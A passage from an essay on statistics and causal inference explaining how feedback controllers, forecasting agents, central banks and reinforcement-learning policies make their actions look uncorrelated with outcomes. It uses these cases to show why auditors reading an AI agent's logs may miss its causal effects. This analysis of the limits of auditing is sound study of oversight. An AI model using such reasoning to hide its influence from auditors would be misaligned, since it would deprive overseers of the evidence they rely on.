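| −0.396 | 1% | 0.0031 | about 800,000 |
| −0.3996 | 0.1% | 0.00031 | about 80 million |

Each time the agent becomes ten times more precise, the auditor needs a hundred times as much data. Finite data also limits the agent's precision, but the agent still needs less data than the auditor. Suppose it estimates the slope of Y on X from N observations and then adjusts α to remove that slope. Its estimate will be off by about one standard error, which leaves a correlation of about 1/√N. By the formula, the auditor then needs about 7.85 × N observations.

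A correlation of 0.0003 is too small to help predict Y from X under present conditions. But if something blocked the compensating route, as the drug that removes insulin does, the full direct effect of X on Y would appear.

Andersen argues that such "apparent" violations of faithfulness are as harmful to an investigator as exact ones. The right intervention could in principle reveal a slight mismatch, but choosing it requires knowing the causal graph, which the investigator is trying to find. Poor measurement can produce the same problem. If a system regains its balance 50 milliseconds after a disturbance, a device that reads it every 500 milliseconds will usually record it as balanced.

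### Near-cancellation by chance

Correlations can also be close to zero without an optimizer. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, study how often this happens in linear models whose coefficients are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They count a model as a near-violation if any two variables that the graph doesn't separate have a correlation or partial correlation within a threshold λ of zero. Exact violations have zero volume, but they lie on many surfaces, some of them curved, and thin layers around these surfaces can together fill much of the coefficient space.

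In simulations with ten variables, each linked to two others on average, nearly all the models were near-violations at λ = 0.1, about 90 per cent at λ = 0.01 and about 70 per cent at λ = 0.001. A sample of size n can't reliably distinguish correlations much below 1/√n from zero, so these thresholds correspond very roughly to samples of a hundred, ten thousand and a million. Some near-violations come from weak arrows. When Uhler and colleagues excluded coefficients near zero, near-violations became much less common in tree-shaped graphs, where only one path joins any two variables. They remained about as common in graphs where many paths join the same variables, because strong effects can cancel there too.

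These figures are a serious problem for software that tries to recover a whole graph, because a single small correlation among many is enough to count. They are less of a problem for an auditor who compares one action with one score. If we draw the coefficients of the two-route model in the same way, the correlation between X and Y is below 0.01 only about 1.1 per cent of the time. Chance cancellation is therefore a minor concern for this auditor, and an agent whose training tunes the coefficients is a much larger one.

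*When Dependence Disappears*, the source of the earlier predator-and-prey example, argues that nonlinear systems can come close to independence without any tuning of coefficients. In a linear model with a single route, the effect of X on Y is the same number in every state, so the dependence vanishes only if that number is zero. In a nonlinear system the effect can vary with a hidden state S, and the log shows only an average. In simplified form,

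P(Yₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) = Σ_s P(Yₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Sₜ = s) × P(Sₜ = s)

where P(Sₜ = s) is the share of time the system spends in state s. Effects of opposite sign partly cancel in this average. The paper grants that exact cancellation is rare, but holds that near-cancellation may be relatively common.

How close the pooled correlation comes to zero depends on how evenly the system divides its time between phases. Suppose X and Y have a correlation of 0.5 in one phase and −0.5 in the other, and each variable has the same distribution in both. If the system spends 60 per cent of its time in the first phase, the correlation in the pooled data is 0.1, which a test can detect with fewer than 800 observations. To reduce it to 0.01, the split has to be 51 to 49. Effects that change sign can therefore weaken a dependence without any tuning, but making it practically undetectable takes a nearly even split, and it isn't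 obvious that ordinary systems achieve one.

The paper's case is stronger for long-delayed effects. It proves that in "strongly mixing" systems, which gradually lose all statistical trace of their earlier states, the dependence between X now and Y later shrinks toward zero as the number of steps between them grows. This requires no balance between phases. An auditor who compares an agent's early actions with a score recorded much later could find no relation for this reason alone, even if the agent was not optimizing anything.

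## How a feedback controller removes the correlation with its own action

A feedback controller can make its action uncorrelated with the signal's value at the same instant, even though the action holds the signal steady. It can do this for a wide range of coefficients, whereas cancelling routes hide a dependence only if something tunes their coefficients, and mixing hides one only over long delays.

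### An output that accumulates past error

Kennaway demonstrates this with a loop that has just two equations. O is the controller's output (its action), P is the signal, D is the disturbance and R is the reference:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

The output changes at a rate proportional to the error, R − P, with the gain k as the constant of proportionality. In the example of a heated and cooled room, P is the temperature in degrees above or below the thermostat's setting, so R = 0. D is what P would be without heating or cooling, and O is the number of degrees the system adds.

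Suppose a cold front lowers D by 5 degrees. The room cools, and the output rises for as long as the room is too cold. After a time of roughly 1/k, the output has added 5 degrees, the error is gone, and the output stops rising. Engineers call this integral control because the output at any moment is k times the sum (the integral) of all past errors.

With R = 0, the controller's equation can be rearranged to P = −(1/k) × dO/dt. The signal is proportional to the rate at which the output is changing, and this settles how the two are correlated:

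Cov(O, P) = −(1/k) × Cov(O, dO/dt) = −(1/2k) × d Var(O)/dt

In a stationary state, the quantities keep varying but their averages and variances stay the same. Because the variance of O is constant, the covariance is exactly zero. Intuitively, an output that stays within bounds rises through each level as often as it falls through it. The room is too cold while the output rises and too warm while it falls, so the errors at any given output level average out. Kennaway proves more generally that if a smoothly varying quantity ends an interval at the value where it began, its correlation with its own rate of change over that interval is zero.

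The derivation uses only the controller's equation. The covariance is zero at every gain that keeps the loop stable, which here means every positive gain, however strongly the output affects the signal and however fast the disturbance changes. If the output takes a time λ to reach the signal, Kennaway puts the upper limit on a stable gain at about 1/λ, and the covariance is still zero below that limit. If the disturbance follows a normal distribution, the values of O and P at the same instant are also independent, so even a more sensitive test on those values would find no dependence.

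The two remaining correlations follow from P = O + D. Since O and P are uncorrelated, the covariance of P and D is the variance of P, and the covariance of O and D is minus the variance of O. Dividing by the standard deviations (σ) gives

corr(P, D) = σ(P)/σ(D)

corr(O, D) = −σ(O)/σ(D)

The better the controller works, the smaller the signal's standard deviation, σ(P), becomes. The signal then loses its correlation with the disturbance, and the output becomes nearly the negative of the disturbance.

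### The simulation

Kennaway simulated the loop for 1,000 seconds in steps of 0.001 seconds, with k = 100 and a disturbance that varied smoothly and at random. The standard deviation of the disturbance was 23.2 times that of the error, so the correlation between P and D should be 1/23.2, or about 0.043.

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation from the formulas | Correlation in the simulation |
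|---|---|---:|---:|
| O and P | Yes, in both directions | 0 | 0.002 |
| P and D | Yes, from D to P | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| O and D | No | −0.999 | −0.999 |

The correlations are close to zero where there is a direct causal link and close to −1 where there is none. D does affect O, but only through P, which is almost uncorrelated with either of them.

The 0.002 probably comes from the time steps. If a program updates the output once per step of length Δt, the covariance of O and P is ½kΔt times the variance of P, which here gives a correlation of 0.05 × 0.043, or 0.002. A controller that acts in discrete steps therefore leaves a slight correlation between O and P, which shrinks as the steps get shorter.

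Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 as noise. The disturbance takes about a second to change to an unrelated value, so neighbouring samples in a run of a million time steps are nearly identical. When Kennaway generated pairs of unrelated waveforms of this kind, their correlations had a standard deviation of 0.023, compared with 0.001 for a million pairs of independent random numbers. By the 1/√n rule, the million samples are equivalent to only about 1,900 independent ones, and 0.05 is a little over two standard deviations.

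An analyst with one run and no knowledge of the loop would therefore dismiss the correlation of 0.043 between disturbance and signal as chance. But the formula predicts it, and Kennaway reports that the correlations change only in the third decimal place from run to run, so someone with many runs could detect it. More runs would not reveal a correlation between output and signal, apart from the slight one caused by the time steps.

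The correlation between output and signal is zero even when the controller works poorly. In another simulation, Kennaway lowered the gain to 1 and made the disturbance vary on a scale of a tenth of a second, ten times too fast for the controller to keep up. The output had little effect on the signal, which mostly followed the disturbance. Output and signal were still uncorrelated, because the output was still the accumulated error.

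### Lags and slow sampling

Richard Kennaway's *Causality does not imply correlation* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, had made a similar argument about electrical circuits years before. The current into a capacitor is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage across it, so a varying voltage causes a current with which it has no correlation. Commenters objected that the comparison should be between the whole histories of the voltage and the current, because the first history fully determines the second, while the voltage at one instant doesn't determine the current at that instant. One commenter pointed out that the current should correlate with the voltage slightly earlier and slightly later.

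The objection is correct and also applies to the control loop. If the disturbance's correlation with its own past falls off in a bell shape, the output in Kennaway's simulation should have a correlation of about −0.6 with the signal a quarter of a second earlier, zero with the signal at the same moment, and about +0.6 with the signal a quarter of a second later.

Kennaway replied that correlations at other lags help only someone who already suspects the relation, and only if the data are frequent enough. The second condition is more serious. In the capacitor example, if the time between samples is longer than the voltage takes to change to an unrelated value, each pair of readings is unrelated to the next, and almost all the information that voltage and current carry about each other is lost. An auditor would have the same problem with a log that has one entry per minute for a loop that corrects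 itself in a hundredth of a second. Similarly, *When Dependence Disappears* suggests that models with time lags would only partly relieve the problem when hidden states affect the system.

### A small unmeasured disturbance

An auditor who could measure the whole disturbance D could easily detect the controller's influence. Among moments with the same D, the output O and the signal P rise and fall together perfectly, because P = O + D. But nobody can measure every influence that D includes.

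Kennaway's third example splits the disturbance into a measured part D₀, with 90 per cent of the variance, and an unmeasured part D₁, with the other 10. If D₁ were absent, O + D₀ would equal P and their correlation would be 1. With D₁ present, the correlation falls to 0.13, because the controller has reduced the standard deviation of the signal P to 0.046, much smaller than D₁'s 0.318.

Kennaway's other figures show that an auditor who holds D₀ fixed would find a partial correlation of only about 0.13 between output and signal. A regression of P on O and D₀ would estimate that one extra degree of heating warms the room by about 0.02 degrees, when the true figure is one degree. Better control makes this worse. With ten times the gain, the partial correlation would be about 0.012, well below the noise threshold for a run of that length.

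*Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* describes a householder who sets the heating each morning from the outdoor temperature. Regressing the indoor temperature on the outdoor temperature and the heating setting recovers both effects correctly, as long as the control is slightly imperfect. The householder never looks at the indoor temperature, so random fluctuations indoors don't influence the setting. In Kennaway's loop, by contrast, the controller senses the signal itself, so the unmeasured disturbance affects both the signal and the controller's output. The disturbance is therefore a hidden common cause of the two variables that the auditor wants to compare.

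### Proportional control

Not every good controller removes the correlation. In proportional control, the output depends on the present error alone. With R = 0,

O = −kP

so output and signal have a correlation of exactly −1. In the room, where P = O + D, this gives P = D/(1 + k). With k = 9, a cold front that lowers D by 10 degrees leaves the room 1 degree too cold, with the heater supplying the other 9. With k = 99, the room is only a tenth of a degree too cold. Raising the gain shrinks the variance of the signal, but the correlation is still −1.

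The sign of that correlation is misleading. Heating warms the room, but in the log the room is coldest when the heater is working hardest, so an auditor who relied on the correlation alone would conclude that heating cools the room.

The standard weakness of proportional control is that it leaves a persistent error. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* describes a cruise control that adjusts the throttle in proportion to the gap between actual and desired speed, and so never quite reaches the desired speed. Adding a term that accumulates past errors returns the signal exactly to its target after a lasting disturbance, a property Blom and Mooij study under the name "perfect adaptation". *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) sets out the equations for both kinds of control, with and without this term.

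Weinberger's integral controller keeps the proportional term as well, which gives

O = −aP − k∫P dt

The signal P is the rate of change of its own integral, so in a stationary state the controller's proportional and integral terms are uncorrelated. The squared correlation between output and signal is therefore the share of the output's variance that comes from the proportional term. If that share is 1 per cent, the correlation is −0.1. The correlation is zero only when there is no proportional term.

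Slime Mold Time Mold's blog post *Control and Correlation* describes a driver who uses the gas and brake pedals to hold a car at 35 miles per hour on a hilly road. If the driver pressed the gas pedal strictly in proportion to the shortfall in speed, the pedal and the speed would be perfectly correlated, however steady the car. The post therefore goes too far when it asserts that no properly working control system will show a correlation between the signal and the means of controlling it.

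Kennaway's contrast between control systems and passive equilibrium needs the same correction, because a proportional controller with a constant reference behaves just like Kennaway's example of passive equilibrium, a ball in a bowl. The ball settles where gravity balances the force pushing it, so its position and the restoring force are both proportional to the push and perfectly correlated.

Measurement noise can hide the correlation that proportional control leaves. Suppose the controller holds the room's temperature to a standard deviation of 0.05 °C, and the auditor's thermometer error has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The correlation in the log is then −0.1 instead of −1, and the auditor needs about 800 independent readings to detect it reliably.

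The controller also acts on noise in its own sensor. If the sensor reads too high, the controller cuts the heating and the room cools, so output and temperature fall together, whereas disturbances move them in opposite directions. In the proportional loop, the two effects cancel exactly when the variance of the sensor noise is 1/k times that of the disturbance. This cancellation depends on tuning, unlike the zero correlation under integral control. The thermostat's winter log will show no relation between heater and temperature only if the thermostat does more than respond in proportion to the present error, or if noise hides the relation.

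When Kennaway let the reference R vary as much as the disturbance D, the integral controller's output had a correlation of 0.718 with the signal, because both followed the changing reference. The output was still uncorrelated with the error, its only direct cause. Repeatedly changing a thermostat's setting likewise makes the heater's influence on the temperature show up as a correlation again.

A proportional controller has the reverse effect. Kennaway simulated one and found a correlation of only −0.041 between output and signal. The paper's text describes the reference as constant, but its table gives the reference a correlation of 0.997 with the signal, so the reference must have varied. Most of the variation in the signal came from the changing reference, and the output, which is proportional to the small error, was nearly uncorrelated with the signal. With a constant reference, the correlation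 would have been −1.

### How this differs from cancelling routes

The covariance of output and signal has two parts:

Cov(O, P) = Var(O) + Cov(O, D)

The Var(O) term comes from the output's effect on the signal. The other term exists because a disturbance usually lasts for a while. For example, the cold that made the heater turn up a minute ago is still cooling the room now. Under integral control, the other term is exactly −Var(O).

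The terms sum to zero, as they do when two causal routes cancel, but only one term is an effect of the output. If the birth control pill's two effects on thrombosis cancelled, forcing women to take it would not change the rate of thrombosis. Forcing the heater up by one degree, however, would make the room one degree warmer.

In the two-route model, changing one coefficient brings the correlation back until the agent retunes another. The integral controller keeps the correlation at zero without retuning. If someone installs a heater twice as powerful, the controller ends up running it at about half the level, and output and signal stay uncorrelated. In continuous time, zero correlation therefore holds for all coefficients that keep the loop stable, rather than only on a thin surface in the space of possible coefficients, so the argument that exact cancellation has probability zero doesn't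 apply.

The controller doesn't need the coefficients either. Steel's city planners had to work out how many police officers would offset the extra deaths, but Kennaway stresses that a feedback controller senses only the signal and the reference, and doesn't need to measure disturbances or model the environment. (Some controllers do forecast disturbances, and they raise separate issues.) Weinberger observes in the 2023 paper that the planners may use feedback too. Instead of calculating the number of officers in advance, they could watch the death rate and hire more whenever it rises.

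That paper analyses a different independence in the same kind of system, using the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. Two balls hang on arms from a spindle that turns with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows, the balls drop and open the valve further.

Weinberger splits the governor's graph into time steps, as Zhang and Spirtes did with their furnace, but includes the feedback, which they left out. A brief change in workload at step 0 changes the engine's speed, which moves the governor's arms, which changes the steam supply and then the speed again. If the engine has returned to equilibrium by step 100, its speed at that step is unrelated to the change in workload at step 0.

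Weinberger calls this a failure of transitivity, meaning that each step in the chain depends on the one before, but the last doesn't depend on the first. This independence doesn't require a second path that cancels the first, so the measure-zero argument fails here too. Even a pendulum with some friction shows the effect, because its position eventually stops depending on an earlier bump.

Strictly speaking, the dependence shrinks but never quite reaches zero. In Kennaway's loop with a gain of 100, a sudden one-degree change in the output alters the signal by e^(−100t) degrees after t seconds. After a tenth of a second, about 0.00005 degrees remain, which is too little for any realistic test to detect.

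The governor would be a poor example of Kennaway's zero correlation, because it is a proportional controller. As Weinberger's 2025 paper emphasizes, it does not keep the engine's speed constant when the workload changes permanently. Under a heavier load, the engine must run slightly slower, because the balls can hold the valve further open only if they turn more slowly. In a precise log, speed and steam would be strongly related, with more steam at lower speeds.

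### Whether the failure matters

Weinberger concludes in the 2023 paper that such failures of faithfulness pose no evident problem for causal inference. They appear only when one extends a graph of short-term causes to a time scale at which the system has already recovered. The short-term graph is correct for short periods, but long periods need a separate equilibrium graph. On this view, turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat is not a cause of the room's temperature in the long run. Weinberger also argues that these failures make causal inference possible in complex systems, because otherwise everything would depend on everything else.

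Kennaway concludes that no method of causal analysis that requires faithfulness applies to control systems. A 2020 version of the paper still describes the violations of faithfulness as robust.

These positions can be compared by applying Weinberger's method to Kennaway's loop. To get the equilibrium graph, one sets the rate of change of the output to zero. The controller's equation then becomes P = R, so the reference alone determines the signal. The other equation gives O = P − D, so the signal and the disturbance determine the output:

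R → P → O ← D

This graph fits the correlations in Kennaway's simulation with a varying reference. The signal follows the reference but is unrelated to the disturbance, and the output is related to both. Kennaway acknowledges that data from control systems are faithful to some causal graph, but objects that such a graph is never the real one. Weinberger would regard this graph as correct for long time scales.

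The graph correctly implies that a colder winter will raise the heating bill without changing the room's temperature, and that turning up the thermostat will raise both. But it lacks the arrow from output to signal, so predictions from it about removing the heater are wrong.

Weinberger accepts this limitation in a 2025 paper. An equilibrium graph holds only as long as nobody interferes with the feedback loop that brings the system to equilibrium, and only the short-term graph shows which variables to leave alone. Weinberger cites Denver Dash's concern that an algorithm such as PC, given only equilibrium data, would return the equilibrium graph without showing where it fails. Weinberger sets this concern aside because the paper starts from a known short-term model.

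Weinberger and Kennaway therefore make mostly compatible claims about different tasks. Weinberger's claim is about whether a correct model exists at each time scale, while Kennaway's is about whether data from a working controller will lead an analyst to the real causal links. They conflict only if "no problem for causal inference" is meant to cover discovering causes from data. If it is, Kennaway has the better case, because the equilibrium graph leaves out the arrow that an auditor is looking for.

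Using a shorter time scale doesn't automatically reveal the causal arrow. The covariance of output and signal at the same instant is zero even while the controller is still responding to a disturbance. The auditor would need frequent data and have to compare values at different times.

Methods that allow loops in the graph do not solve the problem either. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) surveys such methods. Richardson's classic 1996 method still assumes a form of faithfulness, and some feedback structures remain indistinguishable even when that assumption holds. Kennaway examined several of these methods and found that each had a condition that excludes control systems. One method requires the coefficient of a variable on its own previous value to be below 1, which rules out a variable that accumulates another. Kennaway also argues that weaker versions of faithfulness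 fail for control loops, and recommends disturbing the system and looking for a variable that stays steady when the disturbance would be expected to move it.

The claim that "no method" works is still too strong if it covers analysts who measure every disturbance, or who have fast data and look at the right lags. It is harder to say how well existing software copes with controllers under less favourable conditions, because standard tests may not include controllers. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for methods that infer causes from time series, creates violations of faithfulness by making one causal route partly cancel another. Its list of planned additions includes deterministic relations, exclusive-or links and mixtures of causal models, but not feedback controllers.

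## How maximizing a score removes its visible dependence on action

The controllers in Kennaway's simulations sense the signal and correct it after it has moved. An agent that can predict a disturbance can offset it in advance, without this feedback loop. If its predictions are as good as its information allows, its action will again be uncorrelated with the result.

### Offsetting a forecast

Let Y = A + D, as in the heated room, and suppose the agent wants to keep the result Y close to a target τ, in the sense of minimizing the expected squared error. Before acting it has some information I, such as a weather forecast. Its best action is

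A = τ − E[D | I]

where E[D | I] is the expected value of the disturbance given that information. The remaining error is then the agent's forecast error:

Y − τ = D − E[D | I]

The error of a best forecast averages zero for every value of the information I. Otherwise the agent could improve the forecast by adding the average error to it. The error is therefore uncorrelated with every quantity that depends only on I, including the action A, so Cov(A, Y) = 0.

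Suppose the disturbance D is the sum of a part F that the agent can forecast, with variance 9, and independent noise N, with variance 1. The agent chooses the action A = τ − F, so the result is Y = τ + N. The action is then uncorrelated with the result, but its correlation with the disturbance is −9/(3 × √10), or about −0.95. Integral control produces the same pattern.

Some of the methods that expose an integral controller fail here. In Kennaway's loop, the output is correlated with the signal a quarter of a second earlier or later. But if a forecasting agent remembers its past actions, they are part of its information I, so today's error is uncorrelated with them too. Holding part of I fixed doesn't help either, because the error averages to zero at every value of I.

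Zero covariance is weaker than independence. If very cold days are harder to forecast than mild ones, the heating will be high on days when the error tends to be large, in either direction. A test that compares the action with the squared error could then detect a relation.

If the agent offsets slightly too much or too little of F, a small correlation remains between action and result, as with cancelling routes. The correlation is −0.29 if the agent offsets 90 per cent of F, and −0.03 if it offsets 99 per cent. Its sign is misleading, as with proportional control.

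### Friedman's thermostat

Economists have made similar arguments for decades about central banks, which try to offset disturbances to the economy. Inflation is roughly the growth of the money supply, plus the growth of velocity (how often money changes hands), minus the growth of output. Money growth is the action A, and the growth of velocity and output makes up the disturbance D.

Milton Friedman, as quoted in the blog post *Paul Samuelson on where he disagreed with Milton Friedman on macroeconomic policy*, thought that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had been a major source of instability before the 1980s. He thought that around 1985 it began to act like a thermostat, adjusting the money supply to offset changes in output and velocity. The economist Nick Rowe pointed out that a good thermostat hides the furnace's effect on the indoor temperature. In the same way, a good central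 bank could lead someone who compared money growth with inflation to conclude that money has no effect on prices.

Kareken and Solow had used the same argument against Friedman in 1963. Friedman had presented evidence that money affects income, and they replied that a policy which perfectly stabilized income would remove any relation between the two. The correlation therefore depends on how well the central bank stabilizes income as well as on the effect of money. But the thermostat argument doesn't establish that money matters, because inflation could stay steady while money growth varied either if the central bank were skilful or if money had no effect.

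### A Phillips curve that good policy hides

The best worked example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to rise when the economy runs above its normal capacity. By the 2010s this relation was so weak in US data that some economists thought it had disappeared. *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (McLeay and Tenreyro, 2019) shows that a central bank could produce the same data in an economy where the curve always holds.

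Their Phillips curve is

πₜ = βEₜπₜ₊₁ + κxₜ + uₜ

where πₜ is the deviation of inflation from its target, Eₜπₜ₊₁ is the deviation people expect next period, and β is a discount factor. The output gap xₜ is output minus its potential level, and κ, which is positive, is the slope of the curve. The last term, uₜ, is a cost-push shock, such as a rise in oil prices, and a fraction ρ of it carries over to the next period. The central bank chooses xₜ to minimize the loss πₜ² + λxₜ², where λ is the weight it puts on steady output.

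With expectations given, raising x by a small amount raises π by κ times as much, so the loss changes at the rate 2κπ + 2λx. The bank sets this to zero, which gives its targeting rule:

πₜ = −(λ/κ)xₜ

Combining the rule with the Phillips curve gives

πₜ = λuₜ / (κ² + λ(1 − βρ))

Inflation is now a fixed multiple of the cost-push shock, so it looks exogenous, as if the state of the economy had no effect on it. Demand shocks don't affect inflation because the bank offsets them completely.

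McLeay and Tenreyro use the textbook values κ = 0.1275, λ = 0.0213, β = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5. With these values, a cost-push shock of one percentage point leaves inflation 0.79 points above target and output 4.7 per cent below potential. Regressing inflation on the output gap gives a slope of −1/6, the slope of the bank's rule, even though the true Phillips curve slopes upward.

In this simple model, the correlation between inflation and the output gap is −1. A test would detect the relation, but an analyst would get its sign wrong, as with a proportional controller. If the bank cares only about inflation, λ is zero and inflation never leaves its target, so the relation vanishes.

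The correlation can also vanish when the bank makes mistakes. McLeay and Tenreyro add random errors to the targeting rule. These errors move output for reasons unrelated to costs, which helps reveal the Phillips curve in the data. In simulated data, the regression slope is −0.17 when the variance of the cost-push shocks is 100 times that of the policy errors, and −0.09 when the two variances are equal. When the variance of the policy errors is 100 times that of the shocks, the slope is 0.25, and controlling for expected inflation brings it to the true value of 0.1275. By their formula, the correlation is exactly zero when the variance of the cost-push shocks is about 0.39 times that of the errors. An exact zero therefore requires a coincidence, but the correlation is weak over a range of ratios around that value.

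The history of US inflation fits this account reasonably well. McLeay and Tenreyro regress inflation on the unemployment gap (unemployment minus its estimated natural rate), so the Phillips curve should slope downward here. They estimate a slope of −0.94 for 1957 to 1971, but 0.01 for 1984 to 1988 and 0.15 for 1989 to mid-2007. The relation disappeared at about the time Friedman thought the Federal Reserve had acquired its thermostat.

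One way to recover the Phillips curve is to control for cost-push shocks, but an analyst would have to measure every one that matters. Another is to look only at changes in output that come from unexpected moves in interest rates, but these surprises have been small since the 1980s. Furlanetto and Lepetit's survey of this research, *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (2024), notes that central banks try to make policy respond to the economy as fully as possible, which leaves few truly independent moves to study. Anyone who hopes to learn from an optimizing agent's mistakes will face the same difficulty, because a better agent makes fewer of them.

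A third way is to look at wages instead of prices. Most central banks target prices, so they don't offset everything that moves wages, and McLeay and Tenreyro expect the relation between wages and unemployment to be easier to see.

Their preferred method compares inflation and unemployment across cities. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it will counteract a slump that hits every city but not one that hits only Detroit. They used data from 28 metropolitan areas from 1990 to 2017 and controlled for past inflation, expected inflation and the season.

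| Differences removed from the data | Change in inflation per point of unemployment |
|---|---:|
| None | −0.15 |
| Lasting differences between cities | −0.16 |
| Differences between years | −0.27 |
| Both | −0.38 |

Removing the differences between years takes out whatever all cities share in a given year, including national monetary policy. The final slope of −0.38 is nearly twice the steepest slope found in national data for roughly the same period, −0.20.

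### How well the explanation has held up

In a published comment, Rognlie (2020) calls the paper a vitally important reply to those who deny the Phillips curve because the national correlation is weak. Rognlie compares them to people who reject demand curves because a plot of prices against quantities slopes the wrong way. Disagreement has centred on the size of the true slope.

In *Is There a Stable Relationship between Unemployment and Future Inflation?*, Fitzgerald, Jones and colleagues (2022) reach similar results with regional data going back to the 1970s. In their national data, the estimated effect of unemployment on headline inflation shrinks from nearly −1 to zero as the 20-year window moves forward. In the regional data, it stays between about −0.2 and −0.3. They caution that a city's inflation relative to the nation's is partly a change in relative prices, which could move with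 unemployment for reasons unrelated to the Phillips curve.

Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2022), in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, also find that regional slopes have changed little, but they estimate a far flatter slope. Furlanetto and Lepetit list it as −0.055, about a seventh of McLeay and Tenreyro's figure. Hazell and colleagues attribute steady inflation since the 1990s mostly to firmer long-run expectations. But in McLeay and Tenreyro's model, policy hides the curve even if expectations play no part.

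The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. A regression that uses expected inflation a year ahead also picks up the effect of unemployment during the coming year. In a purely forward-looking version of the curve, if 90 per cent of a change in unemployment persists from one quarter to the next, the estimated slope is about 3.4 times the true one. Furlanetto and Lepetit also report an objection by Canova, who shows that regional estimates can be biased if inflation behaves differently across regions.

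To test competing explanations of the weak national relation, Bergholt, Furlanetto and Vaccaro-Grange (2024), in *Did Monetary Policy Kill the Phillips Curve?*, separate movements in US data caused by demand shocks from those caused by supply shocks. If the Phillips curve had flattened, inflation would respond less to output in the demand-driven part. If the central bank had become stricter about inflation, the change would appear in the supply-driven part, which traces the bank's response. They find that the slope has been stable in the demand-driven part but much flatter in the supply-driven part since the mid-1990s, as McLeay and Tenreyro's explanation predicts. Their method assumes only the direction in which each kind of shock moves output and inflation, and Furlanetto and Lepetit acknowledge that such methods leave considerable uncertainty.

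The median estimate across the studies in that survey is that the true slope halved after 1990, again with wide uncertainty. The slope can also rise, as Neri, Conflitti and Lin (2026) found in *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve*. Euro-area firms changed prices more often during the inflation of 2021 and 2022, which made the curve temporarily steeper. Policy has probably hidden much of the Phillips curve, but the curve may also have flattened, and the national correlation can't separate the two effects.

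### Training until the covariance is zero

A central bank uses a model to work out its policy, but a reinforcement-learning algorithm can reach a similar result by trial and error. Many such algorithms follow the policy gradient, the rate at which the expected reward changes as the policy's parameters change.

Suppose a policy draws its action A from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training adjusts μ. Raising μ slightly makes actions above the mean more likely and actions below it less likely, in proportion to (A − μ)/σ². With R for the reward, the gradient is therefore

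dE[R]/dμ = E[R × (A − μ)]/σ² = Cov(R, A)/σ²

Training raises the mean action when higher actions tend to get more reward and lowers it when they tend to get less, so the mean stops changing only where reward and action are uncorrelated.

Take the reward R = −(A − 3)², which is highest at A = 3, and let σ = 0.5. The correlation falls as the mean approaches 3:

| Mean action | Gradient | Correlation of action and reward |
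|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.943 |
| 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

At the end of training, the action still determines the reward completely, so an auditor who tests (A − 3)² instead of A will find a perfect relation with the reward. The auditor doesn't need to know the reward formula to try this, because the average action in the log is by then about 3, and a natural check is whether unusual actions in either direction earn less.

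This works better when the actions vary more. Suppose outside noise with a variance of 1 also affects the reward. If the actions have a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, the squared deviation has a correlation of −0.33 with the reward, which takes about 70 observations to detect. With σ = 0.1, the correlation is −0.014, and detecting it takes about 39,000 observations.

Training may also adjust σ. By a similar derivation, the gradient for σ is Cov(R, (A − μ)²)/σ³, which in the example equals −2σ once the mean has reached 3. Reward is still related to squared deviation, and this relation drives σ toward zero. Developers sometimes add a bonus for randomness to prevent this, and the bonus also preserves some of the evidence an auditor would need.

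When an agent chooses among separate options using an optimal random policy, every action it uses in a given state has the same expected reward. Otherwise, the agent could do better by shifting probability from a worse action to a better one. Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug in three ways. Two pass the tests 80 per cent of the time, and the third passes 30 per cent of the time. If the agent picks between the first two at random, choice and score are unrelated in the log, although switching to the third would cut the pass rate by 50 percentage points.

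When a score is pass or fail, actions with equal expected rewards leave the score fully independent of the action within the state, because the pass rate determines the whole distribution. With finer scores, two actions can have the same average but different spreads. One action might always earn 8 out of 10, while another earns 10 four times out of five and 0 otherwise. A test that compares whole distributions would distinguish them.

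The argument assumes the policy is optimal. But training can stop at a policy that never uses the best action, because an action with zero probability generates no rewards to learn from. The actions it does use would still look interchangeable.

### When the state fixes the action

If several actions are equally good, the agent loses nothing by always choosing the same one. In a standard reinforcement-learning problem where the agent sees the full state, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, so the action is a function of the state Z, written A = f(Z).

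Among cases with the same state z, the action is then always f(z), so for any score r

P(A = f(z), R = r | Z = z) = 1 × P(R = r | Z = z)

The 1 is the probability of the action given the state, so the joint probability of the action and the score is the product of their separate probabilities, which is the definition of independence. The derivation doesn't depend on how R is produced, so the action is independent of the score, given the state, even if the action alone determines the score. This generalizes the earlier thermostat example, in which a fixed rule hid the heater's effect from Dietterich and colleagues' search.

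An auditor can restore some variation by pooling different states, but differences between the states can distort the comparison. Suppose a coding agent passes 80 per cent of easy tasks and 60 per cent of hard ones with a quick method, and a slower, more careful method adds 20 percentage points on hard tasks. To save time, the agent uses the careful method only on hard tasks, so it passes 80 per cent of both kinds. The pooled log shows no relation between method and score, and the auditor can't compare methods within either kind of task because the agent uses only one method for each. If the quick method passed only 50 per cent of hard tasks, the careful method would pass 70 per cent of them, and it would appear to lower the score because the agent passes 80 per cent of easy tasks with the quick method.

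The problem is worse if the agent takes a different action in every state, because the action then identifies the state. The same log fits both a graph where only the state affects the score and one where only the action does, so an algorithm such as PC cannot use the data to choose between them.

A nearly deterministic policy leaves a little evidence of its actions' effects. A regression can estimate an action's effect more precisely when the action varies more within states. If an agent with two options randomly takes the less common one 1 per cent of the time, an auditor needs about 25 times as many observations for the same precision as with an agent that chooses by coin toss. One remedy is to make the agent randomize deliberately.

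### Scores with no room to vary

A score can also stop varying because it has reached its maximum. If every submission passes every test, the score is constant and therefore statistically independent of everything. Its correlation with any other variable is undefined, because the formula divides by the score's standard deviation, which is zero.

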